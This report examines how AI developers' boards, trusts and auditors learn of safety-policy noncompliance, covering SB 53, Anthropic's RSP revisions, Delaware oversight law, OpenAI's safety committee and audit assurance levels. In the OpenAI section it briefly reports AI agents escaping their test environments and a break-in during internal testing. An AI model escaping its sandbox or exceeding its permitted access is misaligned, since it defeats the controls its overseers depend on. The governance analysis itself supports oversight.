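An evaluator might notice that a file of test results has disappeared and sincerely conclude that a manager deleted it to hide a failure, even though the team had announced the day before that it was moving its files. The evaluator may use the channel because the belief is honest. But if the company works out who sent the report and punishes the evaluator, a court might find that the evaluator had no reasonable cause for the belief, and the claim under this section would fail.

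LawAI notes this mismatch and adds that companies could probably identify many of the people who file reports, since the Act does not explicitly bar them from trying. Limiting the channel to covered employees makes this easier because fewer people could have filed a given report. If only nine people worked on a particular biological evaluation, a detailed complaint about it gives its author little anonymity.

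An employee who meets the higher standard has a strong position in court. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the tougher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order the company to stop the punishment while the case continues and can make it pay a successful employee's legal fees.

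The fine, by contrast, is small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation and traces it to section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in that much in about ten minutes. Other violations of SB 53 can bring fines of up to $1 million each. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put its transparency rules in the Business and Professions Code and its whistleblower rules in the Labor Code, which is why the maximum fines differ.

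It is also uncertain what penalty a company would face for failing to share reports with its directors. Section 1107.1 sets no fine, and the penalty in section 1102.5 is aimed at retaliation. If a company forgot to send the board reports for two quarters but did not retaliate against the employees who made them, no employee would have an obvious injury to sue over. Compliance with the quarterly rule may therefore depend mostly on directors knowing about it and asking for the reports.

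### Anthropic's rule and how it changed

Anthropic had promised to tell its board about noncompliance before California required anything. Version 2.2 of its RSP, which took effect in May 2025, required the Responsible Scaling Officer to "regularly update the Board of Directors on substantial cases of noncompliance and overall trends". The officer also had to notify the board promptly of any noncompliance that posed material risk. Cases that posed minimal additional risk could wait for a quarterly summary.

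That wording gave the RSO a good deal of control, because the same person decided which cases were substantial, which risks were material and how to present the trend. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board instead gets quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance "whether substantiated or not". The company's changelog lists no changes to noncompliance reporting in versions 3.1 to 3.4, so the new wording probably dates from the full rewrite in February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect.

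| | SB 53 | RSP 2.2 | RSP 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Covered employees, anonymously | Staff, anonymously | Staff, anonymously or by name |
| What the board must hear about | Disclosures made through the channel | Substantial cases, however the company found them | Reports of potential noncompliance |
| What directors receive | "Disclosures and responses" | Updates on cases and overall trends | Updates on reports, substantiated or not |
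| How often | At least once a quarter | "Regularly" | Quarterly |
| When the board must hear promptly | No such duty | Any noncompliance that poses material risk | A substantiated report that involves a material safety risk |
| If the complaint concerns a senior person | No duty to share it with an accused officer or director | A route to one or more directors if it concerns the RSO | At least one director receives it if it concerns the RSO |

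Including unsubstantiated reports is an improvement because an investigator who is too close to management could dismiss a sound complaint, and under the old wording the board might never have learned of it. Directors who see the rejected reports can notice, for instance, that the company has rejected complaints from four employees about the same team.

The new version is narrower in other ways. In version 2.2, Anthropic committed to tracking and investigating potential noncompliance that was "reported or otherwise identified". The corresponding paragraph of version 3.4 covers only reports from staff, so, like California's rule, it omits approved exceptions and potential noncompliance found through monitoring. It also no longer commits Anthropic to telling the board about overall trends, although directors could work out a rough trend in staff reports from the quarterly updates.

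The duty of prompt notice has also narrowed. In May 2025 it covered any noncompliance that posed material risk. By July 2026 it applied only after Anthropic had determined that a report was substantiated and involved a material safety risk. Anthropic can therefore wait until the next quarterly update to tell the board about a serious allegation it is still investigating. It makes some sense not to alarm directors over every rumour, but by the time an investigation ends, it may be too late for the board to stop a release.

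Anthropic has also cut back what it promises the public. Version 2.2 committed it to periodically releasing information on internal reports of potential noncompliance. The governance rules in version 3.4 provide only that Anthropic "may" give public notice of a report serious enough to go promptly to the board.

Anthropic does not name an investigator in either version. The RSO's duties include "receiving and addressing" reports, so the RSO presumably investigates in ordinary cases. The option of reporting to another executive is newer. Under version 2.2, anonymous reports went to the RSO, except that complaints about the RSO's own conduct went to the board.

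Version 3.4 does not require the director who receives complaints about the RSO to be independent of management. While Sam McCandlish was RSO, the board's contact for such complaints was Daniela Amodei, who was also Anthropic's president. She now also chairs the board, according to Anthropic, and her brother Dario is the company's chief executive. An employee who believed that the RSO had bent a rule under commercial pressure might not have wanted to report it to the company's president, though she may well have handled any complaints fairly. The RSP also does not expressly bar the RSO from seeing a complaint about the RSO.

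Anthropic does not count informal enquiries as reports. An employee who asks whether skipping a test would violate the policy, for example, has not alleged that anyone skipped one. This is sensible for questions about future actions, because people ask more freely if a question does not start an investigation, and a prompt answer may prevent the deviation. But if the question concerns something that has already happened and the answer is "no, that's fine", the matter can end there, without a finding or an entry in the board's quarterly update. A count of enquiries, including how many concerned past events, would let directors see whether this was happening often.

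### What Delaware law expects directors to know

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors still owe the duties Delaware imposes on any board, including a duty of oversight.

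The duty comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid around $250 million after a federal investigation into payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have known about the payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that gave the shareholders very little, and called their claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win. But he also reasoned that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reasonable system for bringing important information to them.

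In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court turned this into a test. Directors can be liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting or control, or if they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings. In either case shareholders must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job; carelessness is not enough. A Delaware company can protect its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

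For years courts dismissed nearly all these claims at an early stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that one could survive. The case concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream company whose products caused a 2015 listeria outbreak that killed three people. Shareholders had used their right to inspect company records and based much of their complaint on what the board's minutes left out.

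According to the complaint, inspectors had found sanitation problems at Blue Bell's plants over several years, and the company's own tests had repeatedly detected listeria. Managers knew this, but the minutes contained no record that they had told the board. The board had received some favourable news about food safety but not the unfavourable reports. It had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing the subject and no procedure requiring managers to report problems to it.

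The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because the alleged facts supported an inference that the board had made no effort to oversee food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. Blue Bell argued that it had followed the food safety regulations and that managers had sometimes discussed operations with the board. The court did not accept this as a substitute for the directors setting up their own system to oversee food safety, even if managers already had one.

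The Delaware Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Shareholders alleged that people inside Boeing knew about weaknesses in the design and that employees had complained to managers about safety. Boeing had no regular process for reporting these concerns to the board. No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not routinely discuss it.

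Boeing's directors received some information that touched on safety. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn gave this little weight because managers had chosen when to report and what to include, and their reports dealt mainly with production and business matters. Boeing's board had not required them to report on safety. If an AI developer must send all staff reports to its board each quarter, its managers have less choice about what directors hear than if they picked the "substantial" cases.

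The Boeing claim also survived because the shareholders alleged that the board had ignored a warning. They said that after the first crash, directors accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe, treated the crash largely as a publicity problem, and did not begin their own inquiry into whether the plane should keep flying. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

Neither decision established that the directors were liable, because at that stage the courts had to assume that the shareholders' factual claims were true. Both cases then settled, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. The decisions are good evidence of what a court considers an adequate complaint, but they do not determine how much oversight is enough.

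An AI developer's board might argue that its position differs from that of Blue Bell's and Boeing's boards, because those companies operated under detailed public safety regulations, while AI developers write much of their safety frameworks themselves. Delaware courts are much more willing to let a claim proceed when directors failed to oversee legal compliance than when they misjudged a business risk. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers, although the full board had allegedly gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. One reason was that the shareholders had not alleged that the company broke any law.

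SB 53 weakens that defence because it requires a developer to follow its published framework, so a deviation can be a legal violation. A breach of the RSP alone is closer to the SolarWinds case, although a shareholder could argue that safety is mission critical at a company whose charter commits it to responsible AI development. No Delaware court has yet ruled on that argument for an AI developer.

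### Whether directors are safer not knowing

A cautious lawyer might conclude from these cases that directors should avoid the raw log. If they receive 200 entries and one foreshadows a disaster, shareholders will quote it in their complaint. Since 2025, Delaware law has also tied shareholders' inspection rights more closely to formal board materials, such as minutes and the papers that directors receive. An entry in the board's papers is therefore easier for shareholders to obtain than one kept only in a safety team's files.

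The incentive mostly affects the form in which directors receive information. Refusing information altogether is legally risky for directors, because the cases against them in both Marchand and Boeing rested largely on their having no regular way to hear about safety. If a board told managers to stop sending noncompliance reports, that instruction would be evidence against the directors in a similar case.

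Receiving a warning is also less risky for directors than it may seem, because they are liable only if they acted in bad faith. A director who overlooks one entry among 200 has not consciously ignored it. In 2023 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against McDonald's directors who had known about sexual harassment at the company, because they had responded to the problem. The response did not have to be perfect. For a director who reads a troubling noncompliance record, the safest course is to ask questions, require a remedy and make sure the minutes record both.

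In an earlier ruling in the McDonald's case, the court held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas of responsibility. If Anthropic's RSO is legally an officer, the RSO has a personal reason to report serious problems to the board, because withholding a red flag could expose the RSO to a claim. Once informed, the board would share responsibility for the problem.

The duty of oversight pushes boards to set up regular reporting on safety and to act on what they learn, but the risk of being sued gives directors little reason to look past a summary to the original entries. The SolarWinds directors avoided liability even though the court regarded their reporting system as far from ideal, and a board that received a truthful one-page summary each quarter would be hard to accuse of making no effort.

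The threat of a suit also depends on someone having an interest in bringing one. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November 2026 in a share sale that valued it at $1.5 trillion. The sale created many more shareholders who could sue. But shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, usually after it has lost money, so a deviation that endangers the public without hurting the company may never lead to one.

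### What a board can do with raw entries

Directors have limited time. Suppose a company makes 200 noncompliance records a year, or 50 a quarter, and a director needs 20 minutes to read each one with its evidence. Reading them all would take nearly 17 hours a quarter, or about two working days, not counting time to ask questions. The burden would grow quickly if software that searches the developer's logs began adding records too.

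A board can receive a one-line list of every entry, and the directors or someone who works for them should choose which ones to open. Some entries deserve their attention regardless of severity, such as complaints about senior executives, repeated exceptions by the same approver and reports that the company rejected without interviewing anyone. Directors are often better placed than a safety team to judge these cases, because the question is whether managers behaved properly. A director doesn't need to know machine learning to notice that the person a complaint was about also closed the investigation.

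Technical questions are harder for directors, who may be unable to tell whether a missing elicitation technique made an evaluation worthless or barely changed its result. Experience in other regulated industries can help with part of this. Vas Narasimhan, whose appointment gave directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust a majority on Anthropic's board, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines, according to Anthropic. With that background, he should know what a well-run investigation of a missed procedure looks like, but he would still need a specialist to explain what the procedure was meant to detect. If the only specialists available work for the RSO, the board again relies on management.

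US law already has a model for complaints that directors should not leave to management. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's audit committee to set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. Its members must be independent of management, and the company must pay for any advisers the committee needs. Anthropic's listing brings it under these rules. Independent directors will therefore oversee the process for reporting falsified revenue at Anthropic, while reports of falsified safety evaluations go to the RSO by default.

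A safety committee with similar powers could read original entries between board meetings, hire its own experts, and interview an investigator without the RSO in the room. It could then do things that no summary allows, such as comparing when a team learned of a problem with when the board did. If the gap was six weeks, the directors could require managers to report such problems within days and make an executive's pay or job depend on it.

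Even a well-equipped committee would see only what staff and software had recorded, and it would depend on the rest of the board to act. If it recommended delaying a major model, it would have to persuade the other directors, who include the chief executive and know what the delay would cost.

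## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's safety committee

How a board responds to a safety problem depends partly on who chose its directors. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses some of the directors and can remove them. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit parent's board can stop a release directly. It is unclear how much either body learns about safety noncompliance.

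### How the trust chooses directors

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it has five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The trust holds one special share, which lets the trustees vote for directors. The share pays nothing, and the trustees cannot sell it.

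The trust's majority on the board is less secure than the stock-market filing by Anthropic might suggest. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains how the seven seats divide:

- The trust elects three directors on its own.
- Shareholders elect three, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

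If the trustees learned that management had hidden a serious deviation and wanted the board to dismiss the chief executive, they could replace their three directors with people who agreed with them. That would secure only three of the board's seven votes, one short of a majority, so they would still have to persuade the seventh director or one elected by the shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees cannot determine directors' everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

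The trust has also been slow to use the power it had. Before the listing it could fill four of the seven seats. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty when the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) described the board in *Anthropic's corporate structure* on 7 October. That left three directors from the trust and three from shareholders, with the chief executive breaking any tie. The trust's directors had lost the majority that Vas Narasimhan's appointment had given them.

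Shareholders can change the trust itself. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who worked on the trust, describes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of stockholders override the arrangement. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. If so, trustees who objected to how the founders had handled a deviation would need much of the staff to side with them, or at least not with the founders.

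### What the trustees can find out

The same lawyers mention an agreement that gives trustees access to the company's resources and information. That access might cover every noncompliance record or only the papers that management prepares for them. Outsiders cannot tell, because the trust agreement was still private in October 2026. A separate voting agreement, which might require the trustees to choose directors in certain ways, was also private. loops thought Anthropic might publish both as part of the listing, and pointed out that the trust has no duty to file anything publicly.

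Those documents determine whether trustees can demand a particular file, hire an expert at the company's expense, or go to court if management refuses. According to an earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, the agreement lets the company and some large, long-standing stockholders enforce the trust's terms. The people whom the trustees oversee may therefore be able to take the trustees to court. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), from the Swiss magazine Bilanz, calls the trust opaque, which is a fair description on this point.

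One publicly known right to information requires Anthropic to notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a change in who owns most of the shares. Those actions do not include skipping a safety test.

The RSP gives the trustees more. Anthropic makes these commitments in version 3.4:

| What the trust receives or can do | When | What it could reveal about deviations |
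|---|---|---|
| Receive the Frontier Safety Roadmap | When Anthropic sets or updates its goals | Missed goals |
| Receive each Risk Report, the internal feedback on it and the decision management took | Promptly after the chief executive and the RSO approve the report | Noteworthy departures from the protections in the previous report, and staff criticism of the draft |
| Receive briefings on training, evaluations, protections and risk analyses | "Regularly" | Whatever the briefers raise or the trustees ask about |
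| Approve or reject a Risk Report | When the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with competitors | Answers that trustees insist on before they approve |
| Request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report | At any time | Weak reasoning or missing information in the report |
| Approve or reject outside reviewers | When Anthropic selects them | Nothing directly, but trustees can refuse a reviewer who seems too close to the company |
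| Advise on changes to the RSP | Before the board approves them | Whether a proposed change would relax a rule that staff had trouble following |

The fourth row concerns cases where Anthropic admits that AI models as a whole pose a high risk but argues that releasing its own adds little, because competitors' models would create the same danger anyway. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the RSP requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report. In ordinary cases, the chief executive and the RSO decide, and the trustees hear about it afterwards.

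The briefings and the two powers over outside review date from version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log. They partly address GovAI's criticism that version 3.0 required independent review only under narrow conditions. The RSP still automatically requires a review only when a report covers a model that can dramatically accelerate AI research and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. The trustees can now request a review in any other case, but they had not done so by August 2026.

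A request for outside review would not entitle the reviewers to see the noncompliance records. They get a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and about 30 days to comment, and Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions. The RSP also allows the review to be private but does not specify whether the trust or the company decides that.

Anthropic promises the quarterly noncompliance updates and prompt notice of serious confirmed cases only to the board. Complaints about the RSO must go to a director, but not necessarily to a trustee. The RSP does not bar Anthropic from sharing all this with the trustees, and it may do so in the briefings, but they have no published right to it.

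In April 2026, for example, Anthropic closed the eleven-month gap in its biological-weapons filters. It described the gap in the Risk Report of 14 August, which the trustees were entitled to receive. They may have heard about it earlier in a briefing, but the RSP set no deadline for telling them. They might never learn of a smaller deviation that nobody considered noteworthy enough for a Risk Report.

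The trustees could ask the directors they elected. But directors owe their duties to the company and must normally keep board papers confidential, so a trustee cannot assume that even a friendly director is allowed to share a file. As a shareholder, the trust could probably also request records under Delaware law, but that process is slow and yields mainly formal board materials. Asking management is easier, unless management is responsible for the noncompliance.

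### Whether the trustees should get the records

The best argument for sending noncompliance records to the trustees is that they have no money at stake. A late evaluation can delay a product worth billions of dollars, and everyone else who might decide whether the delay is worthwhile has some reason to think about the price. Three of the directors answer to shareholders, and the founders own large stakes. Critics expect the listing on 19 November to test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success, as reported by McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*

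The trustees also have to judge directors. Suppose the board is told three quarters in a row that teams have released models internally before finishing the required tests, and asks no questions. A trustee who sees only the Risk Reports might think these directors were doing well. If the trustees also saw the quarterly updates and the board's replies, they would have a reason to elect someone else.

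The records would also make the trust's existing powers more useful. If a quarterly update reported problems with an evaluation that the next Risk Report described as reliable, the trustees would know which section to send to an outside reviewer. They could also give better advice on changes to the RSP. When the company consults them about relaxing a rule, such as the testing deadline it extended in 2024, they should know how often staff have failed to meet it and why.

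Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold summaries of noncompliance from the trustees. They already receive Risk Reports, and Anthropic shares the unredacted versions with at least 200 employees. Sending a quarterly update to five more people would add little risk of a leak. Raw logs are more sensitive because they can expose the people who complained.

The objections about time and expertise are more serious. There are only five trustees, and there is little sign that they have their own staff. Recent appointees include the economist Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, who joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Stubbs's experience with difficult measurements may well help in judging whether a test result is meaningful. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a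 good governance body, not an AI safety body. Like the directors, the trustees would need technical help from outside the RSO's team to learn much from the original entries.

Sending the same records to two bodies can also make it unclear who is responsible. Directors might assume that the trustees would object if a case were serious, while the trustees assumed that the board was handling it. Management could truthfully say that it had informed both. The directors have a legal duty to oversee the company and more power to act within days, so they should remain responsible for each case. The trustees would then check whether the directors had dealt with it, for which they need the board's quarterly update and its response more than every original entry.

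### Critics and staff on the trust's independence

A trustee without a financial stake might still defer to the company's leaders. Critics on AI safety forums have argued for years that the trustees do defer. They say the trust was slow to fill board seats, chose directors without expertise in AI safety, and relied on part-time trustees who heard mostly from management. One critic accepted that the trust had strong formal powers but saw little public evidence that it used them.

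An Anthropic employee rejected the claim that the company's leadership controlled board appointments. The employee said that leaders might influence the trustees but the trust had formal control, and that taking a few months to find the right director was reasonable. The employee described the trust as a backstop that makes sure the company keeps to its mission, not a group that manages it day to day, and said outsiders tend to misunderstand how boards and similar bodies normally work.

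Both sides may be right, since a body can have real power and seldom use it. Acting as a backstop is also a sensible role for five people with other jobs, but someone has to tell them when to step in. Two points in the employee's defence are now out of date. The employee said the trust's power to appoint a majority could not change without its approval. The trustees may have approved the new arrangement, but they now need a committee's consent for the director who would give them that majority. The employee also said that trustees received the company's safety reports before it went ahead with a release. Under the current RSP, they receive Risk Reports after the chief executive and the RSO have approved them, and Anthropic no longer ties those reports to individual releases.

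The critic's most useful suggestion was that a member of Anthropic's alignment science team report regularly to the trust. Ideally, this person would be employed by the trust, hold no Anthropic stock and be someone Anthropic could not dismiss. They could read the noncompliance records, examine the interesting ones more closely and explain them to the trustees. This would probably help the trustees more than receiving additional documents.

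### What OpenAI's 2023 board said it was not told

Helen Toner was one of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. In a May 2024 interview on the podcast *The TED AI Show*, she said that Altman had on multiple occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. As a result, she said, the directors could not know how well those processes were working or what needed to change. She also said that they had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

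Toner gave few details about the safety processes, but the journalist Keach Hagey reports two examples in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman. In late 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. According to Hagey, OpenAI's directors learned of the test only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

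These accounts are second-hand, but if they are accurate, each shows a different weakness. In the first, the directors received a summary, and one of them checked it against the original records, which took a single request. In the second, they had nothing to check, and although the safety board's files might have shown the missing approval, a director would have needed to know about the test to look for it.

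OpenAI rejected Toner's criticism. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to the subject. He said an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale had concluded that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security. Taylor and another new director, Larry Summers, wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman highly forthcoming. Altman also said he disagreed with Toner's recollection.

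The review's conclusion is consistent with what Toner said. A board can dismiss a chief executive because it no longer trusts him, and inaccurate accounts of safety procedures could be one reason why. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers examined what Altman had told the directors about those procedures. Taylor and Summers could describe how Altman treated them in 2024, but they were not on the board in 2022.

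### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI said then that its leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns.

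The committee gained firmer backing in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI made 20 concessions in return, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring. Several of them affect who learns about deviations and what they can do:

- The company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.
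- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It oversees safety practices in developing and releasing models, and it can require extra protections or halt a release.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.
- Within a year, at least one director besides Kolter must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
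- The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission.

On paper, this gives the committee a power that Anthropic's trustees mostly lack. The trust can veto a Risk Report only if the report's argument relies heavily on competitors, and otherwise it has to work through directors. OpenAI's committee can stop a release itself and has delayed some. Kolter testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice. He said its requests for more information had held up a release on many other occasions, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain calls this encouraging but notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the delays affected or why.

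The committee probably also has better access to information. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter sat on the company's board, so those directors should receive the quarterly staff reports that SB 53 requires. Kolter should be able to read them too, because California's agreement lets him attend the company's board meetings and see the information its board gets about safety decisions. None of Anthropic's trustees sits on its board, so they can't get the reports this way.

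The overlap makes the committee less independent because a member who votes on the company's sales plans in one meeting may have to delay one of its products in the next. The attorneys general tried to reduce this conflict by requiring a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, but ten months after the restructuring OpenAI had not named one. Two new directors had joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

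Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help it oversee the company, although it had hired people for its grant-making. The committee's members are part-time, so without staff they have to rely on OpenAI employees to tell them which records matter. Critics see the same weakness in Anthropic's trust. In both cases, the main documents are also private. OpenAI has not published the resolution that defines the committee's authority or explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security".

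That definition matters for the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which happened during internal testing rather than after a release. It is unclear whether the committee could have ordered OpenAI to stop an evaluation, or whether anyone told it about the agents' earlier escapes from their test environments. OpenAI has said only that the committee will oversee its investigation. That is an appropriate job for the committee, but if the investigators ask what the committee itself knew in June, someone outside it would be better placed to answer.

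In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Its commitments are narrower than those in OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one mostly covers models it has released. A breach of the Preparedness Framework during internal testing might therefore fall outside California's quarterly rule, as a breach of Anthropic's RSP alone can. The Preparedness Framework also did not mention the committee's power to halt a release, because OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

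Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI's first annual report to explain how the company kept its safety committee informed as it discovered each incident, and what the committee did in response. If the report gave dates, the attorneys general could check whether the committee had heard about the message board before OpenAI restarted the hacking evaluations on 7 July.

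## Internal auditors and outside reviewers

Directors, trustees and committee members have other jobs, and few of them could tell a trivial deviation from a serious one by reading a test log. They need someone who does not answer to the managers involved, such as an internal auditor or an outside reviewer, to examine the records. Anthropic now has outside reviewers in its offices. In October 2026 it brought in six employees of the nonprofit METR and gave them company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

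### Three questions about one skipped test

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a biological-weapons test before staff can use a new model, and a team gives colleagues the model without running the test.

Internal audit tests whether a company's controls work, so an internal auditor would ask why nothing stopped the release. The auditor would look beyond the one team to the release system, checking whether other untested models had gotten through and whether managers knew. This requires the system's logs and every noncompliance record about releases, including the minor ones.

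A procedural compliance reviewer would check whether the company broke its own rule. The reviewer would need the framework as it read on the day of the release, the dates of the test and the release, any approved exception, and the investigation file. Someone with no knowledge of biology could do most of this work.

A risk reviewer would need the model itself or detailed test results, along with evidence about its safeguards, to judge how dangerous the model was. The noncompliance record would help the reviewer mainly as a warning that a result may be missing or unreliable.

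These reviewers can reach different conclusions about the same episode. If the model proves harmless, the risk reviewer may be satisfied even though the company broke its rule and its release system still doesn't work. A favourable risk review therefore gives a board little information about deviations. A company can also follow every procedure and still underestimate the danger because its test is poor.

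### What an auditor can conclude from each class of record

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* sorts the information an auditor might see into four classes. The last column below applies them to the skipped test:

| Class | Examples | What the auditor might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety policies, governance frameworks, organisation charts | The framework requires the test, and a named executive is responsible for it |
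| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation, designs of controls | The release system is supposed to block untested models |
| Operational | Staff interviews, incident records, results of internal tests | A colleague reported the missing test, and the engineer says the block was off |
| Technical | Logs, code, monitoring systems, model evaluations | The block had been off for six weeks, and three other untested models went through |

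Most noncompliance records belong to the operational class. They contain what somebody noticed and wrote down, so an auditor who sees nothing else can check how the company handled known deviations but can't look for unknown ones.

An auditor with only structural and procedural information can confirm that a control is documented, but would need technical access to check that it is running. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters would have passed an audit without that access during the eleven months when they did not run on its contractor platforms.

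An auditor with restricted access to records should give a narrower opinion. A finding that the company has designed a suitable control is much weaker than a finding that the control worked all year, but a busy director could easily read the two as equivalent. An honest audit report would list the records that the auditor asked for and did not get.

Giving more people access to code or security logs also makes leaks more likely. The paper suggests that a company limit this risk by reserving its most sensitive records for a few auditors, letting them read files in a secure room without taking copies, or restricting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve. The company can also employ a chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. In-house auditors may find it hard to challenge the founders. Fully outsourced auditors may be more independent, but using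 them exposes more secrets to outsiders.

Audit findings also go out of date, some faster than others. The paper predicts that conclusions about a model's behaviour will go out of date quickly, because people find new ways around its safeguards, while conclusions about who can approve an exception should last longer. It cites an average of about 110 days between major model releases. An annual audit would therefore cover roughly three releases, and its findings about the first could be obsolete by the time the board read them. A company could audit its approval process once a year and check its release logs continuously.

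### What developers have promised

Few safety frameworks promise any of this, so seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero for internal audit. A company might have auditors that its framework doesn't mention, but then outsiders can't hold the company to keeping them.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their processes for managing severe risks are adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It does not specify whether an internal auditor, an outside firm or someone else should do the assessment. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, developers pay for outside tests of particular models and for standard security certificates, but there was little evidence in late 2025 that anyone was checking compliance with safety frameworks.

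Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether the company kept the policy's main procedural commitments. Because the review covers only procedures, it could establish that an evaluation finished three days late but not whether the delay was dangerous.

It is unclear whether any results of these reviews are public. The closest thing to a published result is the list of four shortfalls from October 2024, which Anthropic compiled itself. An independent reviewer with access to the underlying records could have told readers whether that list was complete.

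### Four levels of assurance

Two audits that reach the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much trust an audit deserves. At higher levels, auditors see more information and accept less of it without checking.

At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly describe a particular system's properties. The paper describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as the minimum for advanced AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole organisation. The paper proposes it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

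AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, but neither is yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

The paper lists model internals, training processes, records of computing power allocation, governance records and staff interviews among the things auditors may need, with more access at higher assurance levels. Noncompliance records would presumably count as governance records. If a company had 200 of them and had graded 12 as serious, an auditor at AAL-1 might accept a summary of the 12. At AAL-2, the auditor could choose some of the other 188 to read and interview the people who graded them. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that nobody had deleted a record or avoided creating one. That is much harder than reading the existing 200, which is one reason the highest level is not yet achievable.

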